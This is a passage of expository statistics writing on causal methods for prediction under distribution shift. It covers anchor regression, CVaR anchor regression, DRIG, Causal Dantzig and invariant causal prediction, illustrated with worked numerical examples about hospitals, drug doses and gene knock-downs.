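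Protection against arbitrarily large shifts is not always possible either. If an anchor raises the outcome directly and affects nothing else, the residual contains the whole shift for every b, so the worst-case risk grows without limit as γ increases. The risk stays bounded only if there is some b for which the anchor explains none of the residual. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this the projectability condition and note that one can test it on the data. It holds, for instance, if there are at least as many covariates as anchors and the covariance matrix between them has full rank.

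Under this condition, a second study with different shifts in the same directions has the same coefficients for γ → ∞, provided B and M are the same and the noise covariance differs by at most a constant factor. This holds even when the coefficients are not causal. Two laboratories with different batches could therefore agree on these coefficients even if their least-squares coefficients differed.

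If γ = 0 and γ → ∞ give the same coefficients, so does every γ in between, a property Rothenhäusler and colleagues call anchor stability. Under the projectability condition, the predictor's risk is then the same for every shift in the anchor's directions. If, in addition, the graph has no loops, every covariate has an anchor acting on it and no effects cancel exactly, then the coefficients are causal effects and no hidden confounder links the covariates to the outcome. In the running example, the coefficients at the two extremes of γ are 2 and 1, so anchor stability fails, as expected when H affects both X and Y.

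### Choosing γ and the anchors

The theorem gives an interpretation of γ but no way to choose its value. If X, Y and A are jointly normal, γ has a second interpretation that requires no causal model. The predictor's mean squared error depends on the value of the anchor. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that minimising a chosen quantile of this error across anchor values is the same as anchor regression, with γ equal to that quantile of a squared standard normal variable. For the 95% quantile, γ is 3.84. Ordinary least squares, with γ = 1, minimises roughly the 68% quantile.

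The result holds because the error at a given value of the anchor is a constant plus the square of a normal variable. The result gives a natural scale for γ, but only for environments drawn from the same distribution as the training environments, and a hospital in another country may well come from a different one.

In *Comment*, a response to Bühlmann's paper, Didelez (2021) asked how to choose γ and the anchors. According to Bühlmann's reply, one of her points was that γ = 0 can amplify bias. Setting γ = 0 means adjusting for the anchor, for example for differences between batches. If the anchor is an instrument, or nearly one, this adjustment removes variation in X that is unrelated to the hidden confounder, so the remaining variation is more confounded. In the running example, the adjustment moves the coefficient from 1.67 to 2, farther from the causal value of 1.

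Bühlmann agrees that the right γ depends heavily on the nature of the anchors, and he admits that he has no fully satisfactory way to choose it. He makes two suggestions:

- If the anchors really come from outside the system, set γ according to how strong future shifts might be relative to those in the data.
- To predict in new environments, leave out one training environment at a time and choose the γ with the smallest worst-case error on the environments left out. This assumes that new environments will lie within the range of the old ones.

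The second suggestion is easier to follow but gives up protection against shifts larger than any in training, which is much of the method's appeal. The first relies on judgement, though the judgement need not be very precise. For the shift of 1.8 in the earlier example, every γ between 1 and about 18 gives a lower risk than partialling out, least squares and instrumental variables.

A poor choice of anchor is harder to correct. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise choosing the variable across which the predictor should be robust, such as location or batch. The variable must also come from outside the system. A patient's ward would be a bad anchor if doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care, because severity then influences the anchor.

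Bühlmann gives an example that uses the same algebra for a different purpose. Statisticians often adjust for the first few principal components of the covariates, the combinations that vary the most, in the hope that these stand in for a hidden confounder. The calculation is the same as anchor regression with γ = 0, but the components are not exogenous. Adjusting for an anchor brings the coefficient closer to the causal one if the anchor stands in for a confounder, but moves it further away if the anchor is an instrument.

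Some datasets have no variable that could serve as an anchor. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, create artificial environments by giving more weight to patients with certain predicted values. They assume that the noise in the outcome is independent of the causal predictor's output. The causal predictor then has the same mean squared error at every predicted value, so the method penalises predictors whose error varies.

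This covers a narrower class of changes, because the reweighting changes the distribution of the covariates but not P(Y | X). The assumption also excludes the running example, where H affects both X and Y. With normal variables and no shifts, the mean squared error of bX at a given value x of X is 3 + (2 − b)²x². This error is constant in x only for b = 2, so among linear predictors the criterion would select least squares, not the causal predictor. Yang and colleagues need a further condition to identify the causal predictor, but they show that the penalty protects against their reweightings even without that condition.

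### Rare, large shifts

The ellipsoid depends on the average squared shift in training, and an average can hide a few large shifts among many small ones. Londschien illustrates this with two covariates that do not affect the outcome but share hidden causes with it:

X₁ = δ₁ + H₁ + ε₁
X₂ = δ₂ + H₂ + ε₂
Y = H₁ + H₂ + εY

The hidden variables and the covariates' noise terms are independent standard normal variables. In 90% of the data, the first covariate shifts by 1 or −1 and the outcome's noise has variance 2. In the other 10%, the second covariate shifts by 3 or −3 and the outcome's noise has variance 1.

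The average squared shift is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in the first covariate and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 in the second. Anchor regression therefore treats the two directions alike, and its robustness set is a circle. The circle includes the rare shift of 3 in the second covariate, whose square is 9, only if γ is at least 10. But it then includes shifts of 3 in the first covariate too, three times as large as any that occurred there.

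Londschien's alternative, CVaR anchor regression, replaces the average in the penalty. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages only the worst outcomes. For separate environments with weights w_e, average residuals μ_e(b) and residual variances σ_e²(b), the new objective is

Σ w_e σ_e²(b) + γ CVaR_α(μ_e(b)²),

where CVaR_α is the average over the worst fraction α of the data. At α = 1 this is ordinary anchor regression. An analogous theorem holds, with a proof that differs only in the weights given to the training environments. The robustness set is now a union of ellipsoids, one for each way of concentrating the weights on a fraction α of the data.

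If α is no larger than the weight of the smallest environment, the union is the smallest convex set that contains all the training shifts and their mirror images, scaled by √γ. In the example, α = 0.1 and γ = 1 already give a diamond with corners at ±1 in the first covariate and ±3 in the second, which covers every training shift and little else.

One can work out the best coefficients and their risks from the equations:

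| Method | Coefficients | Risk in the common environments | Risk in the rare environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 0.34 and 0.34 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Smallest possible value of the larger risk | 0.34 and 0.35 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 0.09 and 0.09 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| Anchor regression with equal weights, γ = 2 | 0.33 and 0.09 | 3.50 | 2.46 |
| CVaR anchor regression, α = 0.1 and γ = 1 | 0.41 and 0.14 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

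CVaR anchor regression beats anchor regression with γ = 10 in both kinds of environment because it keeps most of the useful association in the first covariate. The second row shows why Londschien does not minimise the larger of the two risks. The common environments have noisier outcomes, which raises their risk whatever the predictor. Minimising the larger risk therefore concentrates on these environments and offers hardly any protection against the rare shift.

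The fourth row uses a simpler remedy from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, who recommend giving every value of the anchor the same weight when some are much rarer than others. With equal weights, γ = 2 is enough to cover all four shifts in the example, and the result is almost as good as the new method's. But equal weights would not help if the large shift occurred in one of twenty hospitals of the same size. CVaR anchor regression is most useful in cases like this, when only a few of many environments are unusual.

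When the shifts are normal, or have any other distribution with elliptical contours, CVaR anchor regression is the same as ordinary anchor regression with a larger γ, so the analyst gains nothing and gets a more variable estimate. In Londschien's simulations of three models with non-elliptical shifts or a curved relation, a smaller α reduced the risk in all three with at least 1,000 observations. With fewer, it could increase the risk in one of them. Small environments are a particular difficulty because their average residuals may be large by chance, and the method may then select them as the worst.

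### Shifts in directions never seen in training

Both methods protect against shifts only in directions in which the training environments differed. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) examines how robust any method can be to shifts in other directions. In its model, shifts act only on the covariates, and one training environment has no shift.

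The difficulty is that the training data do not determine the causal coefficients β in new directions. Comparing a shifted environment with the unshifted one gives

E[X_e Y_e] − E[X_0 Y_0] = S_e β,

where S_e is the matrix of second moments of the shift. The analyst can observe the left side and can also work out S_e. But if no shift ever moved a certain covariate, the equation does not contain its coefficient.

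Suppose two independent blood markers each have variance 1 in the unshifted environment, and the training hospitals differ only in the first marker. The outcome has a regression slope of 0.5 on the second. That slope could be entirely causal, or it could combine a causal effect of 1 with confounding that contributes −0.5, or a causal effect of −1 with confounding that contributes 1.5. All three possibilities give the same distribution of training data.

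A new hospital shifts the second marker by 2 units. If the true effect is β₂ and the predictor uses b₂, the average error changes by 2(β₂ − b₂). If the analyst assumes only that β₂ lies between −1 and 1, a predictor that keeps b₂ = 0.5 could be wrong by 3 on average, which adds 9 to its risk. Ignoring the second marker (b₂ = 0) adds 0.25 to the risk even without the shift, and the shift adds at most 4, for a total of 4.25. No other choice of b₂ has a lower worst case.

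The general result of Kostin and colleagues has the same form. They assume an upper limit C on the length of the vector β. Let β_S be the part of β that the training data determine, and let

c = √(C² − ‖β_S‖²)

be the largest possible length of the rest. If new shifts can have a squared size of up to γ′ in unseen directions, the worst-case risk of a predictor b is its usual worst-case risk over the seen shifts plus

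γ′(c + ‖b_new‖)²,

where b_new is the part of b that lies in the unseen directions. The unknown part of β may point the opposite way to b_new, in which case the two lengths add up.

No method can remove the term γ′c², so the best achievable risk grows in proportion to γ′. Above a certain value of γ′, the best predictor sets b_new to zero, which means it does not use the covariates in these directions. For smaller shifts, it keeps part of the association. In the example with two markers, the best b₂ is 0.36 when γ′ is 0.1 and zero once γ′ reaches 0.5.

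The anchor regression penalty applies only to the seen directions, so it does not shrink b_new. Anchor regression is close to optimal when the unseen shifts are very small, but as they grow, its worst-case risk generally rises faster than the best achievable one. Kostin and colleagues find that if only unseen directions shift, its risk rises at the same rate as that of pooled least squares.

The first test of this used simulated data with 15 covariates, one unshifted environment and six environments with mean shifts in different directions. The causal coefficients were chosen to fit the training data but be particularly unfavourable. When the test shifts stayed within the six training directions, the risk of anchor regression levelled off as the shifts grew, while the risk of least squares kept rising. When shifts in two new directions were added, the risk of every method rose steadily. It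 rose much more steeply for anchor regression and least squares than for the predictor that minimises the new bound, which stayed close to the theoretical limit.

The second test uses single-cell measurements of gene activity. The task is to predict the activity of each of 28 genes from the activity of the three genes most strongly associated with it. The training data combine 10,691 undisturbed cells with 20 cells in which the experimenters knocked down one of the three. The test cells come from the same knock-down, from knock-downs of the other two genes, or from a mixture.

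Anchor regression and a related method by Shen and colleagues, which also covers variance shifts, predicted best when the test data contained only the familiar knock-down. Once a third of the test cells came from other knock-downs, both methods did worse than least squares. The new predictor then had the lowest error, and its lead grew as the share of those cells increased.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages anchor regression because Kostin and colleagues fixed γ at 50 throughout. Since γ = 1 gives least squares, a smaller value would have narrowed the gap. The new predictor also depends on the limit C, which cannot be determined from the training data. Still, the experiment shows that a large γ does not make a predictor robust in general, and can do harm if the next environment differs in a way that the training environments did not.

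### Other kinds of outcome

Anchor regression as described so far requires an outcome for which Y − bᵀX makes sense. Many medical outcomes do not meet this requirement. If a patient is still alive when a study ends, the researchers know only that the survival time exceeds some value. Other outcomes are ordered categories, such as mild, moderate and severe.

*Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) handles these cases with score residuals. An observation's score residual is the derivative of its log-likelihood with respect to a constant added to the model's linear predictor, evaluated at zero. In a normal linear model, this is equivalent to the ordinary residual. When only a lower limit on a survival time is known, a logistic model gives a residual between 0 and 1, because the prediction can be wrong in only one direction. The method then penalises the part of these residuals that the anchor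 explains.

The exact theorem does not carry over, since its proof expands a squared error and relies on the residual being linear in ε + v. *Distributional Anchor Regression* makes the weaker claim that stable residuals can be expected to improve the worst case when the anchor changes. The theorem does not cover nonlinear models either. One can use the anchor penalty with decision trees or neural networks, as Londschien does for taxi fares, but he notes that a guarantee under shifts would need separate analysis.

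## Variance shifts and general changes in the noise

Anchor regression penalises a predictor when its average error differs between environments, so the penalty has no effect when environments differ only in spread. Suppose one hospital follows the running example, X = H + εX and Y = X + 2H + εY, where X is the dose of a drug and H is the severity of the illness. Doctors in a second hospital dose more erratically, which adds an independent random amount with mean 0 and variance 4 to each dose. X and Y average zero in both hospitals, so every predictor bX has an average error of zero in both. The penalty is therefore zero for every b, and anchor regression gives the pooled least-squares coefficient, 1.5, whatever the value of γ. Instrumental variables regression is undefined here because it would divide zero by zero.

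The best coefficient is 2 in the first hospital and 1.33 in the second, because more of the variation in the second hospital's X is unrelated to severity.

### Penalising differences in risk

Shen and colleagues use such differences in a method called DRIG (Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients). DRIG uses their smaller model, Z^e = BZ^e + ε^e, in which hidden confounders appear only as correlated noise and B is the same in every environment. Interventions may act on the covariates, the outcome or the hidden variables.

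Write S_e for the matrix of second moments of the noise, E[ε^e ε^eᵀ]. The assumption that a reference environment, numbered 0, has the smallest noise then becomes S_0 ⪯ S_e for every e. DRIG chooses b to minimise

R_0(b) + γ Σ ω_e (R_e(b) − R_0(b)),

where the weights ω_e add up to 1. The sum measures how much worse the predictor does on average than in the reference environment.

At γ = 0, this is least squares on the reference environment alone. At γ = 1, the reference risk cancels and what remains is least squares on the pooled data. Larger values of γ extrapolate, as if the environments differed from the reference by more than they do. As γ goes to infinity, only the differences in risk matter, and under conditions discussed below the solution is the causal predictor. With equal weights on the two hospitals, the coefficient is

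b = 1 + 1/(1 + γ),

which falls from 2 at γ = 0 to 1.5 at γ = 1 and approaches 1 as γ grows.

If the environments differ only by constant shifts and the reference environment has no shift, R_e(b) − R_0(b) is the squared average error in environment e. Shen and colleagues show that DRIG and anchor regression have the same objective in this case.

### Why the worst case lies at the bound

The proof of DRIG's guarantee is shorter than the one for anchor regression. As before, the residual Y − bᵀX equals rᵀε^e, a linear function of the noise, where r is the same in every environment.

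1. The risk in environment e is E[(rᵀε^e)²] = rᵀS_e r. It depends on the noise only through S_e, and it is linear in S_e.
2. The DRIG objective is therefore rᵀKr, with K = S_0 + γ Σ ω_e (S_e − S_0).
3. If a new environment has noise v, its risk is rᵀE[vvᵀ]r. When E[vvᵀ] ⪯ K, this is at most rᵀKr, and the two are equal when E[vvᵀ] = K.

DRIG thus minimises the worst-case risk over all new environments whose noise v satisfies E[vvᵀ] ⪯ K. Here v is the whole noise of the new environment, whereas in the theorem for anchor regression it was a shift added to the old noise. No cross term arises, so v does not have to be independent of anything, and the set can include rescaled noise as well as added noise.

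### Which changes each method covers

The same argument bounds E[vvᵀ] for several other methods. In the table, μ_e is the mean of the noise in environment e.

| Method | Bound on the second moments of the new noise |
|---|---|
| Least squares on the reference environment | S_0 |
| Least squares on the pooled data | Σ ω_e S_e |
| Anchor regression | Σ ω_e (S_e + (γ − 1) μ_e μ_eᵀ) |
| Group DRO | S_m, if environment m has the largest noise |
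| DRIG | S_0 + γ Σ ω_e (S_e − S_0) |

In anchor regression, γ multiplies only the means. Two training environments have only two mean vectors, so a larger γ extends the protection in at most two directions, however many covariates there are. In DRIG, γ multiplies the whole matrix S_1 − S_0. If the second environment adds some independent variation to every variable, this matrix has full rank, and a larger γ extends the protection in every direction. When the interventions add an independent draw to the noise and γ is at least 1, DRIG's set contains those of anchor regression and both kinds of least squares.

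Shen and colleagues illustrate this with two covariates. A constant shift in both protects in one direction, while a random shift in both generally protects in two. If the second environment disturbs only the first covariate, even a random shift protects in only one direction, and the analyst needs a third environment that disturbs the other covariate. DRIG therefore has the same weakness as anchor regression in directions that never varied in training. DRIG also did worse than least squares on unfamiliar knock-downs in the gene experiment of Kostin and colleagues.

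Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest training risk. If one environment m has the largest noise, meaning S_e ⪯ S_m for every e, it also has the largest risk for every b, so group DRO is least squares on that environment. With two equally weighted environments, this is the same as DRIG with γ = 2, because S_0 + 2 · ½(S_1 − S_0) = S_1. Group DRO has no parameter to extend its protection beyond the largest training shift, and if no environment dominates the others, it is unclear which shifts it covers.

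Group DRO also has difficulty with noisy outcomes because it concentrates on the noisiest environments, as in Londschien's example of rare shifts. In DRIG, if the outcome does not affect the covariates, extra independent noise in the outcome adds the same amount to the objective for every b, so it does not change the solution.

### Two simulated examples

Shen and colleagues compare the methods in two examples with one covariate. Both examples use the earlier model, in which the causal coefficient is 2 and least squares on undisturbed data gives 2.5. The noise terms of X and Y have variance 1 and covariance 0.5. Each example has one undisturbed and one shifted training environment. DRIG and anchor regression both use γ = 5.

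In the first example, the shifted environment adds a normal draw with mean 0.5 and variance 1 to X, so the shift has a second moment of 1.25. The paper plots the exact errors as the test shift grows. One can calculate them from the equations:

| Method | Coefficient | Risk with no shift | Risk when the shift's second moment is 3.1 | Risk when it is 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, reference only | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.53 | 3.88 |
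| Least squares, pooled | 2.31 | 0.79 | 1.08 | 1.97 |
| Anchor regression | 2.24 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Group DRO | 2.22 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| DRIG | 2.12 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Causal predictor | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

DRIG's robustness set extends to shifts with a second moment of 3.1, where DRIG has the lowest risk of all the methods, as the theorem guarantees. For small shifts, it has higher risk than every other method except the causal predictor. Its risk falls below that of group DRO only when the second moment of the shift exceeds about 1.9, roughly one and a half times the training value.

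The comparison with anchor regression also depends on how γ is scaled. Anchor regression with γ = 21 would give the same coefficient as DRIG with γ = 5, because the example has only one covariate and its mean shifts. The smaller the mean shift, the larger γ has to be for anchor regression to match DRIG. In a version with weaker mean shifts, Shen and colleagues found that anchor regression performed almost the same as pooled least squares.

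In the second example, the shifted environment also disturbs the outcome. The draws added to X and Y have means 0.5 and 0.1, variances 1 and 0.05, and covariance 0.1. The test shifts have the same proportions as the training shift but different sizes.

| Method | Coefficient | Risk with no shift | Risk when the second moment of the shift in X is 3.1 | Risk when it is 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, reference only | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 2.98 |
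| Least squares, pooled | 2.35 | 0.77 | 1.05 | 1.87 |
| Anchor regression | 2.32 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 1.69 |
| Group DRO | 2.29 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.57 |
| DRIG | 2.21 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.36 |
| Causal predictor | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.60 |

The causal predictor's risk is no longer constant. Because the shifts in X and Y are correlated, the best coefficient stays above 2 and approaches 2.12 as the shifts grow. As γ grows, DRIG's coefficient approaches the same value. Anchor regression's coefficient approaches 2.2 because the method uses only the means, and the mean shift in Y is a fifth of the mean shift in X. The example favours DRIG because every test shift has exactly the proportions that DRIG learned in training.

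### A hard intervention lies outside the set

Because v is the whole noise, we can test whether DRIG covers a hard intervention just by comparing second moments. In the running example without H, the reference noise has variance 2 for X and 5 for Y, with covariance 2. A hard intervention sets X to an independent draw with second moment s², which changes these values to s², 5 and 0. With the two hospitals from the start of this section, DRIG's bound has 2 + 2γ, 5 and 2. Subtracting the hard intervention from the bound gives:

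| | Noise of X | Noise of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of X | 2 + 2γ − s² | 2 |
| Noise of Y | 2 | 0 |

The determinant is −4 for every γ and every s, as in the earlier comparison with undisturbed data, so one eigenvalue is always negative. Therefore no finite γ covers the hard intervention, even when the intervention reduces the variation in X. The same holds for any training shifts that act only on X, since they change only the top left entry of the matrix.

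The reason becomes clear if one raises b slightly above the causal coefficient. Under every shift that DRIG covers here, X still carries information about H, so a small increase lowers the risk. After a hard intervention, it raises the risk. The DRIG solution always uses some of this information when γ is finite, but the amount becomes very small:

| γ | Coefficient | Added variance in X covered | Worst-case risk over the covered shifts | Risk after a hard intervention with s² = 2 |
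|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2 | 4.00 | 5.50 |
| 5 | 1.17 | 10 | 4.67 | 5.06 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 40 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| ∞ | 1.00 | all | 5.00 | 5.00 |

At γ = 5, the guaranteed upper bound on the risk is 4.67, but the risk under the hard intervention exceeds it. This risk is only 0.06 above the causal predictor's, which no linear predictor can beat in this environment. A large γ is therefore a reasonable precaution against hard interventions on X, although the bound does not apply to them.

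The test result can change if the training environments also vary in the noise of Y. Suppose the second hospital's outcomes have extra independent noise with variance 1. The bottom right entry is then γ/2, and for s² = 2 the matrix has no negative eigenvalue once γ reaches 2. The bound now covers the hard intervention, but only because it is looser. At γ = 2 it is 5.33, higher than the causal predictor's risk after the hard intervention.

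### What the solution approaches as γ grows

As γ goes to infinity, the DRIG solution minimises the average difference in risk. At that minimum,

Σ ω_e E[X^e(Y^e − bᵀX^e)] = E[X^0(Y^0 − bᵀX^0)].

Shen and colleagues call this gradient invariance, because each expectation is proportional to the gradient of a risk with respect to b. In the running example with shifts in X, the expectation is

E[X(Y − bX)] = 2 + (1 − b)E[X²].

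When b = 1, the expected squared error is 2 regardless of how much X varies. For any other b, the error changes with E[X²], so only the causal coefficient, b = 1, satisfies the invariance condition.

Their limit theorem states that if several values of b satisfy gradient invariance, DRIG approaches the one with the lowest risk in the reference environment. If the interventions make the covariates vary more in every direction, there is only one such value. With β for the causal coefficients and η for everything else that enters Y, one can write it as

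b_∞ = β + Δ_XX^(-1) Δ_Xη,

where Δ_XX and Δ_Xη are the average increases of E[XXᵀ] and E[Xη] over the reference environment. This is the earlier formula for least squares with increases in place of the moments themselves. Confounding that is the same in every environment cancels out, and the remaining bias depends only on how the confounding changes.

The limit therefore equals β if the interventions reach every covariate and none acts on the outcome or a hidden confounder. The worst-case risk then stays finite, at E[η²]. The limit is still β if independent interventions also act on the outcome, provided that the outcome does not affect any covariate. But the worst-case risk then grows without bound, since no predictor can compensate for unbounded noise in Y.

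In other cases, some bias remains:

- **The hidden confounder varies.** If training adds an average variance of 4 to εX and 1 to H, the increases are 5 in E[X²] and 2 in E[Xη], and the limit is 1.4. If only H varies, the limit is 3, the coefficient that protects against shifts in H.
- **The outcome varies and affects a covariate.** Take the blood marker from earlier, X = Y + εX, which has a causal coefficient of 0. If training adds an average variance of 2 to εX and 1 to Y, the limit is 1/3.
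- **Some covariates never receive an intervention.** If the covariates and the interventions on them are all independent, each covariate that varies gets its causal coefficient. The others keep their least-squares coefficients from the reference environment, which are causal only if no hidden confounder links them to the outcome.

Shen and colleagues also bound the bias when there are many covariates and a few hidden variables whose effects spread over all the covariates. Under several further conditions, the bias is small when the interventions on the covariates are much stronger than those on the hidden variables and the outcome. As with anchor regression, the robustness guarantee holds even if the coefficients are not causal.

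### Causal Dantzig

With two environments, the limit γ → ∞ gives an older estimator, which Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, designed for finding causal coefficients rather than for prediction. It solves

(E[X¹X¹ᵀ] − E[X⁰X⁰ᵀ]) b = E[X¹Y¹] − E[X⁰Y⁰].

For the two hospitals, E[X²] is 2 and 6, and E[XY] is 4 and 8. The estimate is (8 − 4)/(6 − 2) = 1, the causal coefficient, even though the averages do not differ. The estimator relies on E[X(Y − βᵀX)] being the same in every environment, which the paper calls inner-product invariance. This holds if the interventions add draws to the covariates that are uncorrelated with the noise and do not change the outcome's equation. It still holds with measurement error in the covariates, as long as the error has the same distribution in every environment.

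The paper's example has three covariates and a hidden confounder. Only the second covariate, X₂, causes Y, and the other two are downstream of Y. The covariates' own noise has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. With 1,000 observations from each environment, the estimated coefficients were −0.04, 1.00 and 0.03, close to the true values of 0, 1 and 0. Least squares with unlimited data from the first environment would give 0.43, 0 and 0.14, with a zero coefficient for the only cause. Instrumental variables regression could not have helped because there were too few environments and no mean shift.

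If one environment is undisturbed and the interventions vary independently enough, the causal coefficients are identifiable exactly when every covariate receives an intervention in some environment. Even when some covariates receive none, the estimator's residuals are guaranteed to have the same distribution in any new environment whose additive shifts, however large, act only on covariates that shifted in training. Weak interventions are a problem in small samples because the estimator then divides by differences close to zero. For such cases, and for data with more covariates than observations, Rothenhäusler and colleagues add a penalty that favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients.

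Hard interventions break inner-product invariance. If the second hospital instead assigned doses at random, with the same variance of 6, E[XY] there would be 6 and the estimate would be (6 − 4)/(6 − 2) = 0.5. Ordinary least squares on that hospital alone would give the right answer, 1. An analyst who mistook the randomised protocol for extra variation in dosing would therefore estimate only half the true effect.

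### What the guarantee depends on

The analyst can check the requirement for a reference environment, since S_0 ⪯ S_e holds exactly when the second moments of the observed variables are ordered the same way. The requirement may well fail, for example because one hospital doses more precisely while another has more uniform patients, so neither has the smallest noise in every direction.

If the analyst chooses the reference environment in advance, the derivation above requires only that the average of S_e − S_0 have no negative eigenvalues. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb use this condition for an earlier version of DRIG in *Robust and causal-oriented prediction models from heterogeneous data*. In the current version, the reference is whichever environment has the smallest risk at a given b. This version's guarantee can hold even when no single environment is smallest, but only under further conditions.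 Shen and colleagues generated 10,000 random cases in which no single environment was smallest, each with two similar environments and a much noisier third. The conditions held in 3,480 of them, so about two thirds lacked the exact guarantee.

Estimation also becomes harder as γ grows. For normal noise, Shen and colleagues show that the error in the coefficients shrinks at least as fast as √(p/n), where p is the number of covariates and n is the size of the smallest environment. Their bound on the error in the estimated worst-case risk is also proportional to γ.

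Linearity is a more serious restriction. Yang and colleagues explain that for a nonlinear predictor, larger second moments of the noise do not imply a larger squared error. For instance, the error of a predictor that includes X² depends on the fourth moment of X. If X is always 1 or −1, its second and fourth moments are both 1. If X is 10 or −10 in 1% of cases and otherwise 0, its second moment is still 1, but its fourth moment is 100. According to *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025), earlier causal methods offered guarantees for shifts of limited size only in linear models.

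One can still minimise the DRIG objective over nonlinear predictors. Shen and colleagues tried this with cubic polynomials in two simulations, where a linear model generates the covariates but the analyst observes a nonlinear transformation of one of them. DRIG had the lowest errors in both, but there is no theorem on when to expect this.

Finally, DRIG requires that the coefficients stay the same, including those of hidden variables. The earlier guideline breaks this requirement by halving doctors' response to severity, so that X = 0.5H + εX. The covariance between the noise of X and the noise of Y falls from 2 to 1, while the variance of Y's noise stays at 5. If training shifts acted only on X, the difference between DRIG's bound and the new noise matrix has a determinant of −1, so no finite γ covers this change either. A change in the drug's effect is worse, because it alters the equation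 for Y. If each unit of X raised Y by 1.5 instead of 1, the old causal predictor would be wrong by a further 0.5X, which grows with the dose.

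## What each kind of training intervention reveals about the causes

Anchor regression and DRIG use the differences between training environments without identifying which covariates cause the outcome. An analyst who wants the causal predictor has to identify those causes, and the training interventions determine whether this is possible. For example, a hospital group may worry about a future protocol that fixes every dose, but if its past data contain only small changes in dosing habits, it has to learn the effect of the dose from those.

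### Testing every subset of covariates

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, search for the causes with a method called invariant causal prediction. It relies on the stability of Y's distribution given its direct causes, so it assumes no interventions on Y and no hidden confounding. The linear version has three steps:

1. For each subset of the covariates, regress Y on that subset in every environment.
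2. Reject the subset if the coefficients or the residual variance differ significantly between environments.
3. Report only the covariates that belong to every remaining subset.

A system with one cause and one effect of the outcome shows how this works:

X₁ = ε₁
Y = X₁ + εY
X₂ = Y + ε₂

The equations come from *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022). Suppose the noise terms have variances 1, 2 and 1, and two further environments each have more noise in one covariate. The table gives the regression coefficients, then the residual variance.

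| Subset | Undisturbed | Variance of ε₁ raised to 4 | Variance of ε₂ raised to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | residual 3 | residual 6 | residual 3 |
| X₁ | 1; residual 2 | 1; residual 2 | 1; residual 2 |
| X₂ | 0.75; residual 0.75 | 0.86; residual 0.86 | 0.43; residual 1.71 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.33 and 0.67; residual 0.67 | 0.33 and 0.67; residual 0.67 | 0.67 and 0.33; residual 1.33 |

With all three environments, only the subset {X₁} passes. With only the first two, {X₁, X₂} also passes, but X₁ is the only covariate in both subsets, so the method still identifies the right cause. With only the first and third, the empty subset and {X₁} pass. These subsets share no covariate, so the method identifies no cause. An intervention on an effect of Y can rule out that effect as a cause, but it can't show that X₁ is a cause.

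The method's main strength is that it rarely returns a covariate that isn't a cause. If each test has a 5% error rate, the true set of causes passes with a probability of at least 95%, and whenever it passes, every covariate the method returns is a true cause. This holds however few or weak the interventions are. With a single environment, the empty subset always passes, so the method returns no covariates. The analyst also doesn't need to know which variables the interventions acted on.

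The number of subsets doubles with each added covariate, and 20 covariates give more than a million. Peters and colleagues suggest starting with the empty subset and stopping if it passes, or first using a method such as the lasso to discard most of the covariates.

### How many environments each kind of intervention needs

Peters and colleagues prove that the following interventions are enough to identify all the direct causes of Y in linear models with normal noise and no hidden confounders, given unlimited data. Here p is the number of covariates.

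| Training interventions | Environments | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, on one covariate at a time | p + 1 | the value differs from the covariate's usual mean |
| Noise, on one covariate at a time | p + 1 | the mean or the variance of the noise changes |
| Noise, on all covariates at once | 2 | independent random shifts or factors with continuous distributions |

One of the environments is always undisturbed. Hard and noise interventions require the same number of environments when they act on one covariate at a time, so the choice of covariates to intervene on matters more in this setting than whether the interventions remove any arrows.

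The last row may describe many real changes of environment better than the others. Gene knock-outs, for instance, often affect genes other than the intended one. The result still holds if the coefficients in the covariates' equations change too. It resembles the finding of Eberhardt and Scheines that a single experiment with parametric interventions on every variable can reveal a whole graph. (If researchers could independently randomise all the covariates at once, they would need only that one environment, because an ordinary regression of Y on the covariates would give the causal coefficients.)

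The condition on hard interventions excludes a case that could easily arise in practice. Suppose that Y = X₂ + X₃ + εY and X₃ = −X₂ + ε₃, where X₂ and ε₃ have the same distribution with mean zero. In undisturbed data, X₂ cancels out and Y = ε₃ + εY. Setting X₂ to 0 gives the same equation for Y. Setting X₃ to 0 gives Y = X₂ + εY, which has the same distribution. The empty subset therefore passes, even though both covariates cause Y and each received a hard intervention. Similarly, a protocol that fixes each drug at its old average dose could hide the drugs' effects.

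Such exact cancellations are unusual, and often far fewer interventions are enough. If one cause of Y has an arrow into it from each of the other causes, then for almost all coefficients, a single hard or noise intervention on it identifies all the causes. An intervention on a variable unrelated to all other variables reveals nothing.

### Looking only at whether the risks are equal

Eastwood and colleagues use a simpler criterion, which compares risks and ignores the regression coefficients. Their method, quantile risk minimisation, treats environments as draws from some distribution and chooses the predictor with the lowest α-quantile of risk. At α = 0.9, this is the risk that the predictor exceeds in only a tenth of environments. If one fits a normal distribution to the training risks, the objective is

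mean risk + z_α × standard deviation of the risks,

where z_α is the α-quantile of a standard normal variable. As α approaches 1, z_α grows without limit and forces the risks to be equal. The solution approaches the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risk is the same in every training environment.

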